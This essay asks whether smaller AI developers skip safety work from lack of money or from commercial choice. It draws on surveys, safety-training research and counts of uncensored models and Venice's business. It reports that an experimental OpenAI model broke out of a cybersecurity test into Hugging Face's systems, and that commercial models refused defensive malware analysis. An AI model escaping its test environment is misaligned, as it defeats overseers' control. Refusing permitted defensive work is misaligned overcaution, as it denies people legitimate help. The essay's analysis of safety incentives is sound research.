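# Why smaller AI developers do less safety work: cost or choice?

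## Who the smaller developers are and what safety work they leave out

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models can reduce the risk of harm by removing dangerous material from the training text, training the model to decline some requests, testing it for abilities such as helping to make a weapon, publishing the test results, and screening what people type into the hosted service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most capable models, do all of this to some degree. Many developers of less capable models do much less. Some publish hardly any test results, some train safeguards that are easy to bypass, and a few sell models that refuse almost nothing.

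People disagree about why smaller developers do less safety work. They may be unable to afford it, or they may skip it because permissive models attract users. They may also think the work is pointless or that someone else should do it. The reason matters to anyone who wants them to do more, because free safety tools would help a developer that is short of money but might do nothing for one that is protecting its sales.

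Smaller AI developers range from well-funded companies to individuals who modify models at home on rented computers. Mistral, a Paris company, is small compared with OpenAI, but it raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round in September 2025.

### Follower labs, modifiers and vendors

Mistral, DeepSeek (a start-up in Hangzhou) and Moonshot (the Beijing company behind the Kimi models) are follower labs, which train their own models but trail the most capable ones by some months. They mostly release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a range of Chinese developers who put computational efficiency first and design their models for others to adapt. The brief also finds that their ways of turning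 wide use into income remain unproven, so popularity is a poor guide to how much such a lab can spend.

In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach many companies' models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. The count is by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Hall cited it that September in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

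Modifiers take a model that someone else trained, alter it and republish it. Nous Research, an American company, makes its Hermes models largely by giving further training to models such as Meta's Llama, which produces what is called a fine-tune. It advertises the Hermes models as less prone to refuse. Many other modifiers are individuals who give their work away. A modifier pays only for a little extra training and inherits whatever safety work the original developer did, which the modifier can keep or undo.

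Another group of companies sells access to permissive models. Venice, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees launched in 2024, charges for access to open-weight models and advertises privacy and freedom from censorship. A vendor like this doesn't have to train any models, but it does decide which ones to offer and what to screen.

These groups overlap. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, according to Stanford HAI, and follower labs also run hosted services. But evidence about one group may not hold for another. Even if Venice's subscribers pay for a model that seldom refuses, the banks and ministries that buy from Mistral may want something different. And a well-funded lab that skips a cheap test could have paid for it, but a hobbyist might not have been able to.

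### What the work consists of

| Kind of work | What the developer does | Who notices when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes material such as detailed instructions for handling dangerous pathogens | Sometimes a specialist in the subject |
| Refusal training | Trains the model on examples of requests it should decline | Any user who asks for something near the line |
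| Testing | Measures dangerous abilities, such as weapons knowledge, and dangerous behaviour, such as deception or escaping human control | Almost no customer |
| Safeguards on a hosted service | Screens requests and answers, and closes the accounts of people who misuse the service | Users whose requests would otherwise have met a block |
| Publication | Describes the tests and safeguards in a document that comes out with the model | Researchers, regulators and some large buyers |

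Not every developer can do every kind of safety work. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that modifies an existing model can filter only the data it adds. Screening protects only the hosted service, not copies of the model that people download. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but as Hall points out, people who download an open model can remove its safeguards. The same refusal training therefore gives an open-weight developer less protection than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and the isolated environment it runs in. Whoever downloads an open-weight model usually controls that system, so its developer might come to regard safety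 as the downloader's job.

Customers run into refusals but not tests, so refusals can lose a developer business and give it a motive to limit them. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyze some of the malicious code. Hall reports that Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. This was over-refusal, since the request was defensive and only resembled a harmful one, and it lost the American developers at least part of that job. A single emergency cannot show how often ordinary customers leave over a refusal.

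Testing whether a model lies about its own mistakes, or whether it can answer questions that would stump a trained virologist, doesn't change the answers customers get. Lost sales therefore can't directly explain why a developer skips such tests, though cost could, and so could the belief that the results would change nothing. A developer might also avoid a test because a bad result, once public, may frighten buyers or interest a regulator. Even so, the same company might leave out refusal training to please its users and leave out the tests because nobody on its staff knows how to run them. Asking why it "does less safety work" would then confuse two omissions that have different reasons.

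### The alignment tax and a rule for deciding

Researchers call the added cost of this safety work the "alignment tax." *Alignment tax*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want. The tax can take the form of money, delay or a product that performs worse.

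In a conference talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to lower it, either by speeding up work on the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The other is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping a group of them act together so that none loses out by going first. The talk was about whether AI systems would try to do what people want, which is a deeper problem than a chatbot company's refusal policy, but the distinction applies to both. For example, a free set of safety tests lowers the tax, and a large buyer that insists on seeing the results makes developers more willing to pay it.

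A simple rule puts the two together. A developer does a given piece of safety work only if

C ≤ B and G ≥ C + L.

C is the money, computing power and staff time that the work requires. B is the most the developer could put towards it. L is the sales the developer would lose by doing the work, for instance to a rival whose model refuses fewer requests. G is the gain from buyers won, penalties avoided and harm prevented, counting harm only as far as the developer cares about it. A developer is unable to do the work if C exceeds B, and unwilling if G is less than C + L. A developer can be both, in which case fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

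Suppose a foundation pays the full cost, so C falls to zero. The first condition no longer constrains the developer, but the second still requires G to be at least L. For a test that customers never notice, L is close to zero, so even a slight interest in the result is enough. For refusal training, L may be large, and free training data lowers it only if the data also reduces over-refusal.

B has to mean what the developer could spend on safety. If it meant what managers had set aside for safety, every company that chose to set aside nothing would count as unable to pay for safety work. A lab that has raised a billion dollars and put it all into training is making a choice, even if any safety staff it has have no money. If money were the main obstacle, richer developers should publish more safety tests, so it is worth checking whether they do.

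G poses a different problem because it depends on what the developer believes. A developer convinced that its model has no marginal risk, meaning that it adds no harm beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, will put G near zero without being greedy. Under the rule, this developer and the vendor guarding its revenue both count as unwilling, but evidence might change the developer's mind, while it probably wouldn't change the vendor's finances.

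### Regulators and diplomats had this argument first

In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz, drawing on interviews with American inspectors and the firms they inspected, described three pictures of the rule-breaking company. It may break a rule when doing so is profitable, object to the rule on principle, or simply be incompetent. The first calls for punishment, the second for negotiation and the third for teaching, and Kagan and Scholz warned that a policy based on one picture backfires when the violation has another cause. Incompetence turned out to matter more than a pure theory of deterrence would suggest. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) reported that American workplaces became safer after inspections that ended in a penalty, but that the size of the penalty had little effect. Scholz's explanation was that the inspection made busy managers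 look at a danger they had overlooked. Some AI developers may be in that position, never having worked out C, G or L. Inspectors who went easy on minor breaches by cooperative firms cut injuries more efficiently than rigid ones did, but Scholz argued that this approach still needs large penalties in reserve for firms that will not cooperate.

Scholars of treaties have a similar disagreement. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the wording is ambiguous, the changes take time, or the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was signed, only about half the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as required. Most of the rest were developing countries, which mostly could not comply without technical help.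 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that compliance looks good because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They compared this with judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes by playing easier pieces. They argued that the temptation to cheat grows when treaties require more. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold them to a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

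The two sides make different predictions about what help would achieve. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most parties already want to comply, and money and expertise should bring in most of those that don't yet. They acknowledged that no count of treaties could prove a general tendency to comply, and adopted it as the more useful assumption. Downs and colleagues expected help alone to fail wherever parties gain by breaking the rule. They noted that rich countries that overfished could have afforded to monitor their catches if they had thought it in their interest. They also pointed to oil tankers, where limits on how much oil a ship could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced cargo space, and let ports detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.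 Compliance became almost perfect. In the terms of the rule above, C and L were high, and the threat of detention raised G until it exceeded them.

Applied to AI, the first view predicts that follower labs given free tests and computing time would run the tests, publish the results and strengthen their models' refusals. The second view predicts that they would accept the help, do the parts that didn't lose them customers and leave the refusals as they were. The comparison with treaties slightly favors the first view, because a state that signs a treaty has at least made a promise, while a modifier who republishes a model has seldom promised anyone to test it. The orchestra problem also applies, because even if hundreds of developers took up a free test that took an afternoon and embarrassed nobody, this would be very weak evidence of how many would accept a safeguard that lost them users.

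## The view that smaller developers cannot afford safety work

Some safety work costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer needs suitable questions, specialists who can judge the answers, and computing time to run the model. The cost depends on how thorough the test is and hardly at all on how many customers the model has. Suppose, for illustration, that a good test costs $500,000. A company that earns $1 billion a year from the model spends 0.05 percent of that revenue on the test, while a company that earns $1 million spends half. A developer that gives its model's weights away may earn nothing from them, and it has to pay for testing again when it builds its next model.

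The argument that smaller developers cannot afford safety work rests mainly on fixed costs. In the rule C ≤ B, C is nearly the same for every developer, while B shrinks with the size of the business. Not all safety work has a fixed cost. Screening requests on a hosted service costs less when fewer people use it, though someone still has to build the screening system first.

Impink (2024), a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, argued in a presentation on AI ethics that start-ups face many of the same problems as large firms but lack their legal teams, funding and experience with regulators. Dropping a doubtful dataset or turning down a customer is expensive, and a start-up has no spare money to cover the expense. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published in the HKS Student Review, makes a similar argument based on first-hand experience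 of PerceptIn, an autonomous driving start-up. It warns that rules that vary from country to country could leave the field to the largest firms. A self-driving company has to satisfy its regulators, so these costs reduce its profits. Language model developers can often skip a test without breaking any law, so the same financial pressure would lead them to do less safety work.

### What developers say about money and staff

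*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 developers who build software on models that someone else trained, and a survey of 86 such developers recruited online through Prolific. In the survey, 83 percent agreed that a shortage of staff was an obstacle to safety work, and 74 percent agreed that a shortage of money and time was. Staff shortage tied with poor documentation of the underlying models for the highest average score among eleven obstacles, 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee at a small company said it didn't have a big budget, and another at a medium-sized company said it had no specialist in AI safety. By contrast, an interviewee at a large organisation could take doubtful cases to the legal or compliance team and stop if they said no.

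These answers are weaker evidence than they seem that small developers cannot afford safety work. Seven of the 16 interviewees worked for large organisations, and the percentages combine small and large employers, so they can't show that the shortage is worse at small firms. One interviewee at a large organisation described testing a model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe, which is one of the cheapest ways to test. People may also agree that money is short because managers have put the budget into new features.

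More respondents said they lacked knowledge than said they lacked money. Eighty-six percent said that unfamiliar terms and techniques held them back, and 85 percent pointed to a lack of good benchmarks (standard tests). An interviewee complained that developers had no metric for deciding when a model was safe enough. These are still limits on what developers can do, but money would only partly remove them. These developers resemble the firms that Kagan and Scholz thought needed teaching.

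*The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports a survey of 225 start-ups from early 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In the survey, "ethics" meant mainly privacy and bias. The working-paper version, *Ethical AI Development* (2022), gives a response rate of 6 percent, so firms that cared about the subject may well be overrepresented. The firms had 36 employees on average, and almost half had fewer than eleven. Fifty-eight percent had written principles for ethical AI. Because of those principles, 23 percent had turned down business and 21 percent had dropped training data. So at least some very small companies accepted losses for ethical reasons, even though smaller developers are said to be unable to afford them.

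Funding did not clearly predict which start-ups had principles. Firms that had raised funds before 2020 were no more likely to have them, and in the simplest analysis firms with institutional investors were about 25 percentage points less likely. A more complicated analysis gave a better result for firms with both, so the funding estimates are shaky. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 points more likely to have principles, and those that had already reorganised to comply with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. Bessen and colleagues don't claim to know which caused which, but contact with a demanding partner or regulator seems to have mattered more than funding. That fits poorly with the argument that Impink, one of the three authors, made two years later.

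Follower labs are specifically short of chips. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese labs can buy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference by Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, found that these labs still want more chips, but called the scarcity a managed condition and no longer a crisis. Because of the shortage, engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese-made chips, which leaves them less time to write safety tests. Running those tests also takes up chips that could be used to train the next model.

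The labs mostly talk about chips as a limit on progress, however, so any conclusion about safety is an inference. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, an interviewer asked Zhang Peng, who runs the Beijing lab Zhipu, whether computing power, data or algorithms was the biggest bottleneck for AI development. Zhang answered that it changes over time. Remarks like this are good evidence that follower labs have to ration something, but they give little reason to think that the labs cut safety work first as a result, or that they would use more chips for safety if they had them.

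### Methods the leading companies do not publish

Smaller developers may also lack methods that the leading companies keep to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the MATS research programme, collects statements from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work is unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, responded to a similar complaint by saying that the company does publish most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback against publishing such work. At Google DeepMind, according to the Financial Times, researchers must wait six months before publishing generative AI papers that the company considers strategic.

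Most of this probably has ordinary explanations. Writing up research takes time, and some results would help people attack the models. But the post also describes commercial motives. A company known as the only safe supplier has an advantage with corporate customers that it would lose by publishing its methods. A company that discovers an effective but expensive safeguard might keep quiet to avoid criticism for not using it. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public terms don't appear to cover remedies, and none of the four companies is a smaller developer.

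Keeping a safety method's data private may hold other developers back for only a few months. In December 2024 OpenAI researchers described "deliberative alignment", which trains a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) to recall written safety rules and apply them to each request. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) objected that the method relied on private data and expensive training, and that nobody had published the rules or examples that others would need. By April 2025 they had made their own rules and examples. They took harmful requests from 18 existing collections, removed duplicates to leave about 41,000, and wrote rules for eight categories of harm. DeepSeek's R1 model then reasoned through each request under the relevant rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the results. The researchers kept only answers with perfect scores and chose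 a varied set of 1,000 from those.

A small academic team needed about four months to produce a usable substitute. This is encouraging for refusal training, which outsiders can practise on open-weight models. Outsiders would probably find it harder to reconstruct a company's methods for spotting misuse on a live service, because they can't see its traffic.

### The cost in performance

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, and for a developer that competes on test scores, this may matter more than the expense. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, mainly s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on worked examples of reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained it further on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, using each set separately and going through it five times. DirectRefusal pairs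 every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain longer reasoning. They then tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions, with a second model judging whether each answer was harmful.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
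| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model more capable but much less safe. DirectRefusal then made it very safe but left it worse at reasoning than before that training. Its score on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition fell from 12 to 4. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model also lost accuracy. One lost 8 points on a science test after SafeChain training and became no safer.

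The training took less than 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so almost all of the downside was lost performance. That loss belongs under L in the rule because customers may leave for a more capable model. On its own, the experiment supports the view that smaller developers are unwilling to do safety work at least as well as the view that they are unable to. It supports the second view only if avoiding the loss takes more money or skill than a developer has.

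Later work has reduced the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods help but that a slight loss remains. When Wang and colleagues trained five models on their 1,000 examples, safety scores rose by an average of 40 points and reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1. The changes in reasoning scores ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1.3 for the largest model.

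*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for STAR-1, which lowered the scores of models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters by between 4 and 5 points in tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The paper promotes a rival method and uses a partly different set of tests, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. A developer who uses STAR-1 should perhaps expect a model of that size to lose a few points.

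Their own method works on the small adjustments that make up training. At each step, the computer works out one adjustment, s, that would make the model safer and another, r, that would make it reason better. Each is a long list of numbers, one for every parameter. If the two pull in partly opposite directions, so that s · r is negative, the method replaces s with

s′ = s − ((s · r) / (r · r)) r.

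This removes the part of s that opposes r, so s′ · r is exactly zero. To a first approximation, the safety adjustment then does not affect reasoning, although small errors can still build up over many steps. The average score on general abilities fell from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion parameters and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion, differences small enough that they could easily be noise.

Over-refusal was harder to remove. Before any safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 percent of harmless requests in three test sets. It refused 22 percent after the new method, even though the training included examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and 35 percent after STAR-1.

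The better method also needs more equipment. Sun and colleagues used eight H200 chips for the smaller models, but 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Here the loss of performance does support the argument that smaller developers cannot afford safety work. A well-equipped lab can use computing power and expert time to keep its model's scores up, while a poorer one uses a crude method and accepts lower scores, or skips the training. But anyone who trains a model of that size from scratch already has access to many chips, so the requirement would be a much greater obstacle to someone modifying an existing model than to DeepSeek.

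Developers who modify existing models can also weaken their safeguards without meaning to. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study, compared 32 models and found that further training, or training one model on another's answers, can systematically weaken safeguards. Someone who fine-tunes a model for legal drafting may therefore have to do safety work just to keep the protections the original developer built in, and may not know it. The study ranked three reasoning models as the safest, two from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a model can evidently have both strong reasoning and strong safeguards when a capable developer works on both.

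### What has become cheap and what has not

The main reply to this view is that some useful safety measures now cost very little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove material related to biological weapons. They first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. More than 90 percent of documents did not and were kept without further review. They then used a small language model to choose which of the rest to remove. The full filtering process added 0.83 percent to the computing used for training and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

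The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as before on general tests. They also resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with the safeguards the researchers had added after training. This result partly answers the complaint that safeguards on open-weight models are wasted effort because users can remove them.

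The low figure depends partly on work that others had already paid for. To train the filter, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark's collection of more than 24,000 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant. A developer who wanted to filter for chemical weapons or hacking would need a comparable collection for that subject. But once a collection exists, every lab can use it, so a fixed cost that is too high for each developer separately may be small for all of them together. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt or that the model finds through a search tool.

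STAR-1 is cheaper still, and developers who modify existing models can use it even though they cannot filter the original training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on its 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight A5000s, workstation chips far less powerful than the H100. Many hobbyists could manage those six chip-hours. Wang and colleagues also reduced over-refusal by adding up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The models then answered 78 percent of borderline but acceptable requests, up from 69 percent, but their average safety score fell from 94 to 90. The dataset was released for non-commercial research, so a company would need permission to use it in a product or would have to build its own.

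Expert testing has not become cheap in the same way. Anyone can download multiple-choice questions about virology, but those O'Brien and colleagues used measure only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To learn whether a model would give a beginner real help, a developer needs people who know the laboratory work, and needs them again when the next model is more capable. A hosted service also needs monitoring for as long as it runs. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 85 percent agreed that a lack of monitoring systems was an obstacle, and one interviewee said the system needs constant updates because customers' questions and problems keep changing. AI models can do some of the work. STAR-1 and SAVeR² both used GPT-4o to grade answers that people would once have been paid to read, but people still have to decide what counts as dangerous and what to do about a bad result.

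If smaller developers skip safety work mainly because they are unable to do it, developers with more money should do more of it, and free methods should spread soon after they are published. Developers should also skip expensive work more often than cheap work. For example, a follower lab short of funds would filter its training data and train its model to refuse, but would not publish expert tests of weapons knowledge. A lab that trains from scratch can't blame the price of chips for skipping a filter that uses less than 1 percent of its computing. It might not have heard of the method, or might lack expert-marked documents for the subjects it worries about, but those excuses weaken with time. A hobbyist who fine-tunes models at home has a good excuse for not hiring a virologist, but could probably spare 45 minutes for refusal training.

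## The view that permissive models attract users and revenue

A developer that can spare 45 minutes for refusal training may still decide against it because some users want a model that refuses less. On the view that this demand explains weak safeguards, a follower lab loses the customers who want the most capable model, so it has to offer something the leaders don't. One option is to help with requests that the leaders refuse because they consider them harmful or distasteful. Refusing these requests mostly protects people other than the customer, such as the target of a fraud, so the customer has little reason to pay for the protection. The developer seldom has to pay for the harm either. A lab that becomes strict while its rivals don't also loses customers to them.

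Suppose two similar labs each have 100,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month, and a fifth of them would switch suppliers because of refusals. A lab that becomes strict on its own loses up to $200,000 a month, which is L in the rule C ≤ B and G ≥ C + L. If both become strict together, neither loses subscribers to the other. Christiano's idea of helping developers act as a group fits this situation well, but it fails if unhappy subscribers can go to someone outside the group, such as someone who modifies models and gives away uncensored versions.

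The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its strength depends on how many people want a permissive model, what they pay for it, and whether the money goes to the labs whose safeguards are in question. Labs that trail the leaders can also compete on price, or by letting customers run the model on their own computers. Strict safeguards may win some customers as well as lose others.

### The supply of uncensored models

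Most uncensored models are free. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company, counts uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 17,727 candidates by searching the site for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewing everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30 percent as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on home computers.

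The researchers also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16 percent each. The researchers classed 411 applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. They classed the rest as ambiguous, because those applications could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

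No person checked the classifier's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. Human review produced a lower figure in an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which two security professionals read through GitHub projects for a week. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and classed 14 of them, or 6 percent, as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Both figures could be right, because the 10a Labs search was later and wider and used a different definition, but the 25 percent is a rough estimate until someone checks a sample by hand.

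The people who make uncensored models look more like hobbyists than companies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced such a model, and 61 percent of them had published just one. A company trying to make money from permissive models would probably release new versions as better source models appeared. Only 22 accounts produced 31 percent of the originals, but that doesn't show that they earn anything from them.

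Supply also grew because models became easier to produce. Producers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The lower effort could explain that surge even if demand had stayed the same. New applications also increased, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. But their growth sped up before the surge in models, when uncensored models became easier to install.

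Most of the source models came from companies that had trained them to refuse some requests. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models account for 84 percent of the entries that 10a Labs could trace to a Western family, and Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80 percent of those with a Chinese origin. The Chinese share of new entries rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then settled a little below half. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's popularity and found no sign that modifiers preferred Chinese models because they were laxer. Modifiers apparently choose popular models and remove the safeguards themselves.

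### How much people use them

Downloads are a better measure of demand than the number of repositories, the folders in which people publish models, because a repository may have a million users or none. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected download counts for 8,608 repositories of uncensored models that existed in September 2025. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, only about 12 percent more than the 38.4 million for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model of a popular size with its safeguards in place.

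Even that comparison may overstate the popularity of uncensored models, because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would also pick up models whose makers hadn't changed the safeguards. On the other hand, download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories, and the study covers only Hugging Face. Downloads also don't show how many users a model has, since someone who rents a new computer each week may download the same model every time.

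Compressed versions made up almost half of the repositories Sokhansanj studied but only a tenth of the downloads, so many of the 8,164 repackaged copies in the 10a Labs study may have hardly any users. The copies still make a model hard to remove, because they stay up on other accounts after its maker deletes the original.

Lin and colleagues arrived at a much larger total. They trained software on models whose status they knew, then used it to infer which other models were uncensored, based on their descriptions and the models and data they were built on. It identified 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. These averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million altogether.

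| Study | What it counted | How it identified them | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, January 2024 to March 2026 | Search terms, then one pass by GPT-5 | Not counted |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories, including copies, to September 2025 | Search terms and filtering rules | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models, including copies, to July 2025 | Software that inferred a model's status from its origins, with a check of 84 models | About 179 million |

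The difference comes largely from the definition. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or nobody ever added them. The ten most downloaded models on their list account for about 85 million downloads, nearly half the total. Three are Mistral's own releases, four are research models that the non-profit group EleutherAI published before ChatGPT existed, and two come from Hugging Face. Only one, a role-play model, comes from hobbyists. People had many reasons to download the other nine, including that they were free and good for their time.

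The 1,643 applications in the 10a Labs study had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of about seven each. A star is roughly a bookmark. Sexual role-play and storytelling projects averaged 3.7 stars. Most of these projects look like things people built for themselves or a few friends.

### What users want from a permissive model

The strongest evidence of large demand concerns role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or conversation. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. By late 2025, about a third of it went to open-weight models, and role-play made up about 52 percent of that third, which would be roughly a sixth of all traffic on the site. Programming, the next largest use of open-weight models, made up 15 to 20 percent of their traffic.

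"Role-play" is a broad label here that covers both dungeon adventures and erotic chats, because the researchers combined the categories for role-playing games, adult material and creative dialogue. They could not see what anyone had written, so they relied on a Google classifier that read the beginning of about one prompt in 400. OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to it in return for a discount, so the sample probably overrepresents people who watch their spending.

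Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players choose open models partly because these have fewer content filters. OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 is consistent with that. Closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, handled about 70 percent of role-play traffic in May and 42 percent by the autumn. But open models also improved over those months and were often cheaper, which matters a great deal to people who chat for hours. Closed models would also be unlikely to keep 42 percent of the traffic if refusals made them useless for fiction.

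Very little of this role-play seems to need a model that refuses nothing. Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025 was uncensored. Lin and colleagues' wider definition would count more, but ordinary models must still have handled most of the traffic. Many role-players apparently want a cheap model that will stay in character through a dark or sexual scene. A lab could satisfy them with a model that still refuses to help with weapons or malware.

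People also have lawful reasons for wanting fewer refusals. A crime novelist may want help writing convincing criminals. Security staff need to examine malicious code, and American models refused to help Hugging Face do this after a break-in at the company. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may want a model that runs at home, where no company keeps a record, and may not care whether it is uncensored. Lin and colleagues found that the descriptions of 390 uncensored models mentioned medical advice or anatomy, and 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. They label all of these functions malicious, which is too harsh for a question about anatomy.

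People also choose modified models to avoid political censorship. The second most "liked" model on Lin and colleagues' list is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Someone who chooses it to read about Tiananmen Square isn't asking for help with a crime, and a lab whose model answered such questions from the start would remove that reason for modifying it.

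People download the same permissive model for lawful and unlawful purposes. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80 percent on average and the ordinary ones with 19 percent. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for defrauding people, rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. So the incentive argument can hold even if few customers want to do harm, because a developer can earn its money from lawful users such as novelists while fraud victims bear the losses.

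### Venice and the Dolphin models

Venice shows that a company can make money in this market. Its best-known uncensored model is based on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter open-weight model. Venice commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to produce a version that would seldom refuse requests. According to 10a Labs, Venice reported a refusal rate of 2.2 percent. In a description included in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the Dolphin makers say that the goal was the most uncensored version of the Mistral model and that it became the default for all Venice users.

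The model is cheap. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists it at 20 cents per million input tokens and 90 cents per million output tokens, and a million tokens is enough text for several novels. A role-play chat program is among the applications that send it the most traffic. Venice sells a separate uncensored role-play model for 50 cents per million input tokens. It also lets people download the commissioned model for free, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 projects use either the commissioned model or Venice's paid service, and at least one of them imitates a notorious tool for cybercriminals.

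In July 2026 Venice raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) put its revenue at more than $70 million a year, based on the latest months, and Venice said it had become profitable in the first quarter. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reported more than 3.5 million registered users and about 45 employees. Revenue is therefore about $20 a year per registered user, though most users presumably pay nothing.

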